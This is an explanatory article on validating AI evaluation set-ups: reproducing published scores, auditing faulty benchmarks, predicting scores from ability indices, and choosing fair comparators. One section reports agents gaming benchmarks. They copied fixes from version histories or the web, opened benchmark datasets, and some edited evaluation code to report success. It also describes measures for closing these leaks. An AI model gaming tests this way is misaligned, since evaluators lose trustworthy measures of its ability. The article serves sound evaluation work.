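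Moonshot AI has built tests to find these faults. Its K2 Vendor Verifier sends a fixed set of conversations to another company's copy of Kimi K2, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. It then compares each response with a stored one from Moonshot AI's own service, including whether the model called a tool and with what arguments. Because the stored responses serve as the reference, no one has to decide which answer is right.

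vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a search that began with this test. vLLM is open-source software for serving models. On about 4,000 requests, Moonshot AI's service made 1,286 valid tool calls, while a copy running on vLLM made only 218. The engineer built the full prompt outside vLLM and sent it to a more basic interface that applies no template. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to be in the way vLLM applied the template. vLLM was silently discarding a setting that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn, and without that marker the model often just continued the user's text.

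After that repair, the engineer found two smaller faults. vLLM converted empty messages into a data structure, which the template then printed into the prompt as text. vLLM also discarded valid tool calls if their identifiers differed slightly from the official format. After the repairs to the template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007, but 318 calls were still invalid. Many of these were for tools that the current request hadn't offered. Moonshot AI's service prevents such calls with extra software that restricts what the model can generate, so a copy of the weights alone can't be expected to match its results.

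In 2026 Moonshot AI released a broader version of its test with its K2.6 model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that wrong sampling settings had caused a significant portion of the odd scores that users complained about. The new test therefore checks first that a provider enforces the right settings, and runs the benchmarks only if the provider passes. The benchmarks target particular faults. A five-minute image-reading test finds broken image handling. The mathematics competition AIME 2025 produces long outputs, which reveal memory and precision errors that short tests miss. The official service scores 98.4% on it. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot AI sells access to its own service, so it has an interest in how its competitors look, but it has published the code for every part except the SWE-bench test.

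### Scores that are too high

A score above the published one deserves the same investigation as a low score, even when better elicitation seems to explain it. The agent may have found the answers, or the environment may be letting it skip the work.

The Decoder gives the example of IQuest-Coder, a 40-billion-parameter model that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The test environment contained each project's full version history, including changes made after the bug report, and the model had read the fixes there. The same fault affected SWE-Bench Pro. CAIS collected transcripts in which agents searched the history or the web for the fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions this way.

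Other routes are less obvious. In the cases Kirgis and colleagues collected, security agents found challenge answers in blog posts, web agents opened the benchmark's own dataset, and agents asked to reproduce a figure read the result from a text file. Some agents changed the evaluation code to report success.

A possible leak doesn't prove that the score is too high. Kirgis and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o3 once looked for a solution that had leaked into a file's metadata but failed to find it. If nearly all attempts to use a leak occur in failed runs, the leak has added little to the score. If many occur in successful runs, the evaluator should close the leak and rerun those tasks. Marking the suspicious passes as failures would be too strict, since the agent might have solved some of those tasks without the leak.

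Closing a leak can take several steps. CAIS's software moves the version history to a hidden folder, gives the agent a new history with a single entry, and restores the original only for scoring. It also blocks five GitHub addresses. CAIS warns that more capable models may still find a way around these measures.

### When the published result is wrong

Sometimes the evaluator's set-up is sound and the benchmark is at fault. An item may be faulty if almost every model fails it, especially if stronger models fail it more often than weaker ones. Kirgis and colleagues used both signs to identify suspect airline tasks in tau-bench, then checked each one by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had expected actions that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

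When the faulty tasks were removed, the share of tasks that agents completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 agents. These figures imply that the agents averaged less than 2% on the faulty tasks. The true rise in measured ability is uncertain, because removing tasks that agents fail raises the average even when the tasks are sound. A search that starts from failures also tends to miss faults that make tasks too easy, such as those that let an agent pass by doing nothing.

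OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a similar audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution needn't have. For example, one test imported a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

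These percentages apply to tasks chosen because a strong model had trouble with them. About 82 tasks are faulty, or 16% of the full benchmark. The leading models scored 95% or more in September 2026, so they must have passed at least 57 of those 82. If all 82 were impossible, no model could have scored above 84%.

A possible explanation is OpenAI's second finding, that all the models it tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. This suggests that this material was in their training data. On one task, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and GPT-5.2 correctly recalled in its reasoning which software version had introduced it. Such recall raises scores while the faulty tests lower them, so a score on this benchmark can look reasonable even though both faults affect it. Some models may also have become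 better at guessing what hidden tests will require.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter marked 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Auditing agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers working separately judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). The two groups disagreed most about tests that check too little and let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so those may contain further faults.

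Mathematics problems with a single correct answer can be just as unreliable. After a second review of a random sample, Epoch AI once estimated that about one in 20 FrontierMath problems needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on June 12, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 of the original 350 problems as corrected and 12 as removed. Experts had reviewed every problem before release, so expert review does not guarantee a sound answer key. Scores rose on the new version but rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch AI posts collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

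If a benchmark turns out to be faulty, an evaluator shouldn't adjust a sound set-up just to reproduce the published score. The faulty version can still be used to check the implementation, since its faults should affect the published run and the evaluator's run equally. Once that check succeeds, the evaluator can report the new system's score on the corrected version.

### Matches that mislead

A score can match even though the set-up has one of the faults described above. In the MMLU case, LLaMA 7B scored 34.2% with EleutherAI's harness and 35.1% with the original code. An evaluator who used it as the only reference model would have seen a gap of 0.9 points and approved a set-up that lowers LLaMA 65B's score by 14.8 points. The scoring rule raised the scores of weak models and lowered those of strong ones, and the two effects cancelled out for LLaMA 7B. A second reference model, much stronger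 or weaker than the first, would have exposed the difference. The stronger of the two should be close in ability to the system the evaluator wants to test.

Two systems can also have similar totals but differ on individual results. After the repairs to vLLM, Kimi K2 attempted 1,325 tool calls on it, 3% more than the 1,286 on Moonshot AI's official service. But the detailed results imply that about 240 of the vLLM calls came in cases where the official service made none, and about 190 of the official service's calls came in cases where vLLM made none. Some of this difference is ordinary variation between runs, and a second run on the official service would show how much.

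The closest match in CAIS's work on SWE-Bench Pro was for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 51.4% against Anthropic's published 51.6%. With the same scaffold, the next version, Opus 4.6, scored 3.3 points more than Anthropic had reported. Perhaps the scaffold raised both scores, but some other difference, such as the blocked access to published fixes, cancelled the gain for the older model. Chance could also explain these results. Even if the two set-ups were equivalent, both scores came from a benchmark in which OpenAI later judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken. Rerunning the benchmark can't reveal a fault that both runs share, so the evaluator needs to read some transcripts even when the scores agree, including transcripts of passed tasks.

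## Checking a new evaluation that has no earlier results

A new or private test has no published score to reproduce. An older test's published scores can't be reproduced in practice if they all belong to retired models. In both cases, the evaluator can still use scripted guessers and reference solutions, but checking the rest of the set-up requires running real models and working out from other evidence what they should score.

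### Reference models in a known order

A ranking is the easiest result to predict. The evaluator picks several models whose order on related tasks is well established, writes that order down, and runs them all on the new test. Four models can finish in 24 orders, so if the scores were unrelated to ability, the expected order would appear by chance one time in 24. With three models, it would appear one time in 6. If the evaluator also accepts orders in which one pair of neighbours is swapped, 4 of the 24 orders pass, and the check with four models is no stricter than an exact match with three.

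The models need to differ enough in ability that one can be expected to score higher. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale of general ability. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 126.2 (90% interval 120.8 to 130.1) and Claude 3 Opus scores 126.5 (122.1 to 128.9). These scores are too close to predict which model should do better on a new test.

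Each gap must also exceed the noise in the new test. Suppose four models would score 39%, 49%, 59% and 68% on an unlimited supply of similar items. With 100 items, a sound test would put all four in the right order about 76% of the time, if the models' errors are independent. With 400 items, it would do so about 99% of the time.

Many faults don't change the order in which models rank, so seeing the expected order is weaker evidence than "once in 24" suggests. In the MMLU case, EleutherAI's harness still ranked the four LLaMA models by size, so an evaluator who used only that family would have missed the problem. Adding Falcon 40B would have revealed it, so it's worth including models from more than one developer.

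### Predicting a score from other benchmarks

A predicted score is more demanding than a predicted order. The usual formula comes from item response theory, which researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

p is the expected score and a is the slope, which sets how quickly the score rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, models with ECIs of 140, 145 and 150 should score 25%, 48% and 72%. On WeirdML, a machine-learning test with a slope of 0.08, the same models should score 39%, 49% and 59%. A steep test therefore needs fewer items to rank these models, but it is poor at distinguishing between models that are much weaker or much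 stronger.

Models and benchmarks can share a scale because their results overlap. If one model has taken tests X and Y, and another has taken Y and Z, their scores on Y link all three tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only differences in ability affect the predictions, so the scale needs fixed points, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

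The slope and difficulty of a new test are unknown, so the evaluator estimates both from reference models. Two models are enough to determine the curve, and the evaluator can then check it with a third. For example, the first two could be a model with an ECI of 130 that scores 20% and a model with an ECI of 150 that scores 70%.

1. Convert each score to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives −1.386 and 0.847.
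2. Divide the difference by the difference in ability. The slope is 2.233/20, or 0.112.
3. Find the ability at which the log-odds are zero. The difficulty is 130 + 1.386/0.112, or about 142.4.
4. Put the third model into the formula. With an ECI of 145, it should score 57%.

If the third model scores 35%, the residual (the actual score minus the predicted one) is −22 points. Whether that is large depends on how far scores from a correct implementation usually fall from the curve. Ho and colleagues' fit had a mean squared error of 0.0098, so a typical miss was about 10 points. Epoch AI models a score's standard deviation as 2σ√(p(1 − p)), where σ is its value at a score of 50%. With σ at 10 points, the third model's score has a standard deviation of 9.9 points. The two scores used to fit the curve are just as noisy, and they add 8.6 points of uncertainty to the prediction. The combined standard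 deviation is 13.1 points, so the residual is only 1.7 standard deviations, and one at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Even with many more reference models, a residual would have to reach about 19 points to be significant at 5%. Predictions can therefore reveal a very large drop in score, but finding a fault that changes the score by 5 points still requires reproducing a known score.

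The evaluator also has to prepare the new scores the same way as the index. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, and it rescales scores so that chance performance is zero. On a four-option test, the predicted 57% would correspond to a raw score of 68%. The index also uses each model's best score across effort settings and providers, so a run at low effort may fall short of the prediction even if the implementation is correct.

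A score near the middle of the range also gives the most precise estimate of a system's ability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this with a simplified model of FrontierMath Tier 4, in which a score of 50% determines a system's ECI to within about 0.75 points and a score of 95% only to within about 4. The post assumes equal noise at every score, which exaggerates the difference, since scores vary less near the ceiling.

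### When a large residual is real

Models with the same general ability can have very different strengths. In one of Epoch AI's tables, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and one setting of Claude Opus 4.1 both have an ECI of 138.6. On a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, Gemini scored 73% and Claude 40%. Ho and colleagues similarly found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of locating photographs, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. They treat this as weak evidence that the developers optimise for different abilities.

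An evaluator can often tell such differences from faults by checking the model's residuals on related benchmarks. If Claude Opus 4.1 scores 20 points below prediction on a new mathematics test and on two established ones, the new test is probably working. A shortfall on the new test alone is a reason to read the transcripts.

Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for well-known benchmarks. This would inflate a model's ECI, so the model would also fall short on a private test, whose questions it couldn't have prepared for. Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks that major developers report with benchmarks that they don't. Estimated abilities were slightly higher on the reported ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. This average result doesn't rule out the problem for a particular model.

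Predictions based on older models can also fail when a new kind of model appears. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a language model compared transcripts of correctly solved easy items to estimate how newer models would do on harder ones. For models released in late 2025 and early 2026, the squared error was about a fifth of what it would have been if every new model were assumed to match the average reference model. But when the researchers used reference models from late 2024, the method underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. An evaluator who saw new models beat a prediction in this way might have suspected that answers had leaked.

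### How far rankings carry over

Expected orders and predicted scores both depend on the assumption that a model's standing on other benchmarks carries over to the new one. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this assumption with 61 models from six families on 24 benchmarks. They ranked the models as released, then fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training questions, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and ranked them again on the test questions.

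They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order on both benchmarks minus the share in opposite orders. It runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. For the models as released, tau averaged 0.51, which means that about one in four pairs of models were in opposite orders on two benchmarks. Agreement was only slightly higher between similar benchmarks. Tau averaged 0.52 among nine tests of language understanding and was 0.56 between two mathematics tests. After the models were fine-tuned, the overall average rose to 0.74, and agreement improved for 95% of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

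Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to some models having been trained on far more material like a given test than others. On NQ-Open, a question-answering test, Qwen1.5-14B ranked 50th as released, next to a GPT-2 model about one-fortieth its size, and 16th after fine-tuning. An evaluator who expected larger models to rank higher would have suspected a bug in the evaluation harness.

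A reversed pair is therefore weak evidence of a fault. Suppose 30% of new set-ups have a fault that scrambles the order and so reverses any given pair half the time. A sound set-up would reverse a pair 24% of the time, the rate implied by a tau of 0.52. One reversed pair then raises the chance of a fault from 30% to 47%. If tau were about 0.72, as it was for the language tests after fine-tuning, one reversed pair would raise the chance to about 60%.

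These rates probably overstate the problem for carefully chosen models. The study counted every pair of models, including those of nearly equal ability, and covered only models of up to about 14 billion parameters, many of them not trained to follow instructions. Disagreement should be less common among models that differ widely in ability. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, Ho and colleagues' single ability score explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores.

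Fine-tuning the reference models on spare items would make their order more reliable, but it requires access to the weights and enough items to spare. Zhang and colleagues used only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, which a small private test won't have.

The set-up can also change the order of the models even when nothing is wrong with the implementation. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) studied base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants. They compared combinations of eight set-up choices, such as the number of worked examples and the way of presenting the options, on 26 small models and 80 tasks in four languages. Two reasonable set-ups ranked six Norwegian models in nearly opposite orders, disagreeing about 12 of the 15 pairs (a tau of −0.6). The six models differed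 only in their training text, so no outside evidence could show which order was right.

Qian and colleagues needed models whose expected ranking was more certain, so they used saved copies of the same model from different points in its training, since more training should usually mean a higher score. They tested 11 copies of each small model and measured how closely its score followed the amount of training, how far the best score was above chance, and how stable the rankings were. For the small models, the probability assigned to the correct answer was a much better measure than accuracy, which gives no credit for progress until the right answer overtakes the others. The advantage was considerably smaller on three larger models.

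An evaluator can use this method when a developer has published such copies, preferably of a model close in size to the one being tested. The method shows whether training affects scores on the test, but a test of some narrow skill could pass as easily as a test of the intended ability. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

### Models known to have or lack the property

If nobody has ranked models on the behaviour a test measures, the evaluator can check the test on models trained to show or avoid that behaviour. For example, to check a test of whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, the evaluator can train one copy of an open model on conversations in which the assistant gives in, and another on the same number of conversations in which it politely holds its ground. The first copy is a known positive and the second a known negative. Because both copies had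 the same amount of training, a difference between their scores should come from the behaviour.

A known negative is most useful if it resembles the positive on the surface. For example, a copy that apologises at length but keeps its answer would expose a grader that counts apologies. The evaluator can also train copies on mixtures in which 10%, 25% and 50% of the conversations show the behaviour, and check that the scores rise with the share. Using instructions in the prompt instead of training takes less compute, but a low score could then mean that the model ignored the instructions.

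A test of knowledge can be checked by running it on a model whose training data ended before the events it covers. If the questions concern events in 2026, a model whose training data ended in 2024 should score no better than chance without web access. A higher score suggests that the options or the wording reveal the answers.

Fine-tuning a model on a test's own training questions creates a known positive, a model that should have more of the ability being tested. Zhang and colleagues used this to screen benchmarks and dropped six because of anomalies, such as more than 20% of the models failing to improve after training. Either the training or the test could have been at fault in such cases, but the scores were a poor basis for conclusions either way.

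Detecting a few known positives is limited evidence that a test works. If a test flags all ten of ten positives, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence (0.05^(1/10)). Ten copies of one base model trained on similar conversations also give less information than ten unrelated models. Deliberately trained behaviour may be more obvious than behaviour that arises naturally, so a test can catch every trained positive and still miss subtler cases.

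### A second implementation and planted faults

Another check is to have a second team build the evaluation from its written description, without seeing the first team's code. The teams first score the same stored outputs, which tests the scoring alone, and then each run the same reference model. Any disagreement beyond ordinary variation points to a mistake by one team or a gap in the description. If rebuilding the full evaluation would take too much work, the second team can implement just the scoring and the prompt for 50 items. If the test is private, the second team can use made-up items in the same format.

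Agreement between teams is convincing only if their mistakes are independent, which they won't be if the teams share an answer key or a software library. For example, Zhang and colleagues left Gemma models out of one analysis because the harness's way of moving through long texts gave unreliable results for them. A second team using the same harness would have had the same problem.

The evaluator can also test the checks by planting faults in the harness. One person makes a change, and a colleague who doesn't know what it is runs the baselines and looks for the problem. The table lists the expected results for five faults, inferred from how each one works.

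| Planted fault | Expected order | Predicted scores | Second implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key shifted by one letter | Reversed, since stronger models give fewer wrong answers that match the key | The fitted slope is negative | Reveals it, if the team aligns the key itself |
| One correct answer in ten discarded at random | Usually unchanged | Mostly hidden, because the fitted curve absorbs the loss | Reveals it |
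| Token limit too low | Models that reason at length drop | Large negative residuals for those models | Reveals it, if the description gives the right limit |
| Wrong template for one model | That model drops, if the loss exceeds the gap to the next | A residual, visible only if the loss is large | Reveals it, if the team writes its own template |
| A tenth of the reference answers wrong | Usually unchanged | Mostly hidden | Misses it, if both teams use the same answers |

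The results give a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. If the baselines reveal seven of ten planted faults, and the team has found six real ones in the same way, the estimated total is 6/0.7, or about nine real faults, with about three still hidden. With only ten planted faults, the detection rate could be from 40% to 89%, which would put the total between 7 and 15. The estimate also assumes that the real faults are no harder to find than the planted ones.

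Some of the trials should use an unaltered harness, to measure false alarms. Ho and colleagues measured false alarms for a method that detects sudden accelerations in AI progress. When they planted an acceleration in simulated data, the method usually detected it within two to three months, but it also reported one 38% of the time on average when the data contained none.

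## Choosing AI systems and methods as fair comparators

Whether a comparator is fair depends on the claim it has to support. Suppose a company's new coding agent completes 70% of a set of tasks and last year's version completes 50%. The result supports the claim that the new version is better than the old one, but it doesn't show that the agent is worth buying, because a customer could choose a rival's product or a short script that has a cheap model retry whenever the tests fail. If the company also changed the scaffold, the result doesn't show that its new model is more capable either.

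| Criterion | What goes wrong without it | How a reader can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the claim | The result is accurate but answers a different question | The comparator is not something the reader could use instead |
| Strength | An ordinary system looks like an advance | No simple method in the results, an outdated rival, or an unusually large gain |
| Equal elicitation | The gap reflects the effort spent on tuning | The publication describes tuning for the new system only |
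| Equal compute and tools | The gap reflects the budget or access to the web | Missing costs, or "with tools" in a footnote |
| Same items and scoring | The gap reflects easier questions or a more lenient grader | Different versions or subsets, or scores copied from several publications |
| A competent and preferably disinterested tester | The rival performs badly through error or neglect | The rival scores higher when its own developer or a neutral party runs it |

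### The best alternative and the simplest one

A claim of progress requires a comparison with the best current alternative. The best alternative changes often, so the comparison should include a date. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely cited index of benchmark results, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

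A claim that a complicated method is worth the trouble also needs a comparison with the simplest method that might do the job. Simple systems have been beating elaborate ones for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, on which the most advanced AI could not beat plain statistical methods.

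Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, looked for the same problem in recommender systems, which suggest products or articles to users. Of 18 papers from four leading conferences that proposed neural networks for this task, they could reproduce seven with reasonable effort. They compared these seven networks with simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, and gave each tunable method 35 trials to find good settings. For the neural networks, they used the settings their designers had reported as best. Six of the seven networks did not consistently beat the simple methods. The seventh did, but it did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

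One of the six, Collaborative Memory Networks, had beaten every baseline in its original paper, which didn't say how those baselines were tuned. In the rerun on the CiteULike-a dataset, the network put the right item among its top five suggestions 80.7% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the best simple method. That small gap might partly reflect luck, since the best simple method was picked from several, each with 35 trials, and compared with one network. But on another dataset, Epinions, recommending the most popular items to everyone, which has no settings to tune, scored 54.3%, while the network scored 42.0%.

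A follow-up study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural approaches. The first study suggests that this happens because researchers often compare a new network only with older networks. If the older ones never beat a simple method, beating them proves little, and the new network becomes a weak baseline for the next paper.

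In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) found similar problems in research on fluid flow. Machine-learning programs that approximately solve the equations of fluid flow are attractive mainly for their speed. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 (79%) used a weak baseline and 14 used a strong one. They considered the other two doubtful.

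They applied two rules. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal runtime. A standard solver could be hundreds of times faster at a coarse resolution than at a fine one, so it is unfair to time a rough machine-learning answer against a very precise standard one. The second is to compare against a standard method that is efficient for the problem, and choosing one takes expertise.

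McGreivy and Hakim also used stronger baselines to repeat the comparisons from ten articles. In nine cases the stronger baseline was at least 100 times faster than the original one, and in seven it beat the machine-learning solver. They mainly picked highly cited articles on simple shapes, so the result may not hold for the whole field. The 79% figure depends on their judgement, although they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure. Articles with strong baselines tended to report smaller gains, so a very large improvement is a good reason to check the baseline closely.

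### Simple methods in alignment research

Similar results have appeared in research on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that represent a language model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, which would help them identify and change what a model is doing.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AxBench*, a benchmark that compares sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. One task was steering, or making the model's output reflect a chosen concept, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. The other task was detecting a concept in the model's internal activity. A very simple method did well at this by subtracting the average activity on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Sparse autoencoders were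 not competitive on either task.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes, which are small classifiers trained directly on a model's activity. They chose difficult conditions in which they expected sparse autoencoders to help, such as scarce data and wrong labels. The autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. They also seemed promising for finding badly labelled data, but a simple alternative that the researchers built worked about as well.

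Later work suggests that part of the deficit came from poor elicitation. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, selected features by their effect on the model's output instead of by the inputs that activate them. This improved steering by a factor of two to three and made sparse autoencoders competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make a different objection in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept, so it can't find one nobody has thought of. Losing to probes therefore counts heavily against using sparse autoencoders to detect known concepts, but much less against using them to explore.

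### Unequal tuning

Tuning one system more than another can produce a lead even if the two are equally good. Suppose every configuration of both systems has the same true score, and the measured scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. The developer tries 20 configurations of the new system, reports the best score, and runs the baseline once. The expected maximum of 20 normally distributed values is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the new system leads by about 3.7 points on average. Each of the 21 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the new system wins 20 times out of 21.

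| Configurations of the new system | Configurations of the baseline | Average lead from luck alone | Chance that the new system comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 2.3 points | 83% |
| 20 | 1 | 3.7 points | 95% |
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 points | 99% |
| 20 | 5 | 1.4 points | 80% |
| 20 | 20 | 0 points | 50% |

Confidence intervals don't reveal this problem if they are computed as if the winning configuration were the only one tried. The 3.7 points can look statistically significant, and rerunning the scoring code on the stored outputs will reproduce them exactly.

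Scoring the chosen configuration on a separate test set removes the advantage it gained by luck, as it does for the best of several prompts. In the example above, the average lead falls to zero.

Real configurations also differ in quality, and a separate test set doesn't correct for that. Suppose their true scores and the measurement noise each have a standard deviation of 2 points. The measured scores have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the best of 20 beats a single baseline configuration by 5.3 points on average. Half of this lead disappears on fresh items. The other 2.6 points are a real improvement from the search, but the baseline would probably have gained as much from a search of its own. A fair comparison therefore needs equal search budgets as well as separate test items.

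An equal budget can mean the same number of trials, the same compute or the same hours of skilled work, and each definition can favour a different system. A method with two settings may reach its best score within ten trials, while one with a dozen settings may need hundreds. With equal compute, a method that uses less compute per trial gets more trials. Reporting each system's score after 1, 5, 20 and 100 trials would let readers see whether the ranking depends on the budget.

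### Equal compute and tools

An agent that calls a model many times should at least beat a simple way of spending the same money. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) tested three simple strategies on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, with five runs of each:

- "Retry" asks GPT-4 again if its program fails the example tests in the problem.
- "Warming" does the same but raises the temperature as it goes, so that later attempts differ more.
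- "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to dearer ones only after a failure.

Retry solved 92.0% of the problems for $2.51, and warming solved 93.2% for $2.45. None of the elaborate agents in the study was significantly more accurate than warming, and one of them cost over 50 times as much. Escalation solved 85.0% for $0.27, about a ninth of the cost of warming. These strategies depend on having tests to run, so they're much weaker comparators for work that a program can't check.

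Counting only the resources used per run can also be too narrow. McGreivy and Hakim point out that speed comparisons leave out the time spent generating data and training the solver. If training takes 1,000 hours and each use then saves one hour, it takes 1,000 uses to recover the training time.

Access to tools can matter as much as money in a comparison. *Fugu vs GLM-5.2 vs Mythos*, by the journalist Akshita Singh, compares published scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects. Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 64.7% and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 54.7%, both with tools. Fugu Ultra, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, scored 50.0%, labeled "text-only" in a footnote.

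The 10-point gap between Mythos and GLM-5.2 is reasonable evidence that Mythos is better if the two had similar tools. The 14.7-point gap between Mythos and Fugu Ultra is harder to interpret. On this benchmark, "text-only" usually means leaving out the questions with images, so the two may have had different questions as well as different tools. Fugu is also a system that passes each task to one or more other companies' models. A buyer can reasonably compare it with Mythos, but its score is weak evidence of how good Sakana AI's own model is. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* avoids differences in tools by testing every model without them on 1,000 selected questions from the exam.

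### The same items and scoring

Comparison tables often combine scores from several publications. In Singh's table, the Anthropic column gives Mythos's score for some benchmarks and Opus 4.8's for others, so a reader could wrongly conclude that one model achieved all the scores in the column.

Mixing sources can also change the size of a lead. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, on the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, gives scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, of 57.9% for Astra and 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic has since given the same score for Astra, which suggests it copied the published figure instead of running Astra again. Artificial Analysis has reported 60% for Astra.

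The difference between Astra's two scores, 57.9% and 60%, is probably noise. Artificial Analysis gives each model three attempts at each of 66 tasks. If Astra had an even chance on half of the tasks and always got the same result on the rest, its average score would have a run-to-run standard deviation of 2.5 points. But the choice of score affects the comparison with Fable 5.1. Astra leads by 2.1 points if both scores come from the launch coverage, and by 4.2 if Astra's score comes from Artificial Analysis and Fable 5.1's from the launch coverage. A fair comparison would take both scores from the same tester, but even then 66 tasks are too few to establish a lead of this size.

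### Who runs the comparator

Developers know less about a rival's model than about their own, have less reason to get the best from it, and are less likely to notice errors in its score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how OpenAI changed five results in its launch post for Astra after publication. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%. Astra's own hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Some changes helped Anthropic, and companies often finalise their set-ups in the last hours before a launch, so the edits don't prove bad faith. But a reader who quoted the table on the first day may have quoted a number that OpenAI no longer stands by.

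A neutral tester has less reason to favour one side but may not know a model's quirks. It is probably best for the neutral tester to run every system after each developer has had a chance to comment on the settings. Developers shouldn't see the test items or get repeated attempts, since either would bring back the problem of unequal tuning.

### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much these choices matter. The benchmark, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is the number of actions a human needs divided by the number the agent needs, squared and capped at 1.

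ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it summarises long conversations, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results on the Semi-Private set, whose games are not public (costs are rounded to the nearest $100):

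| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
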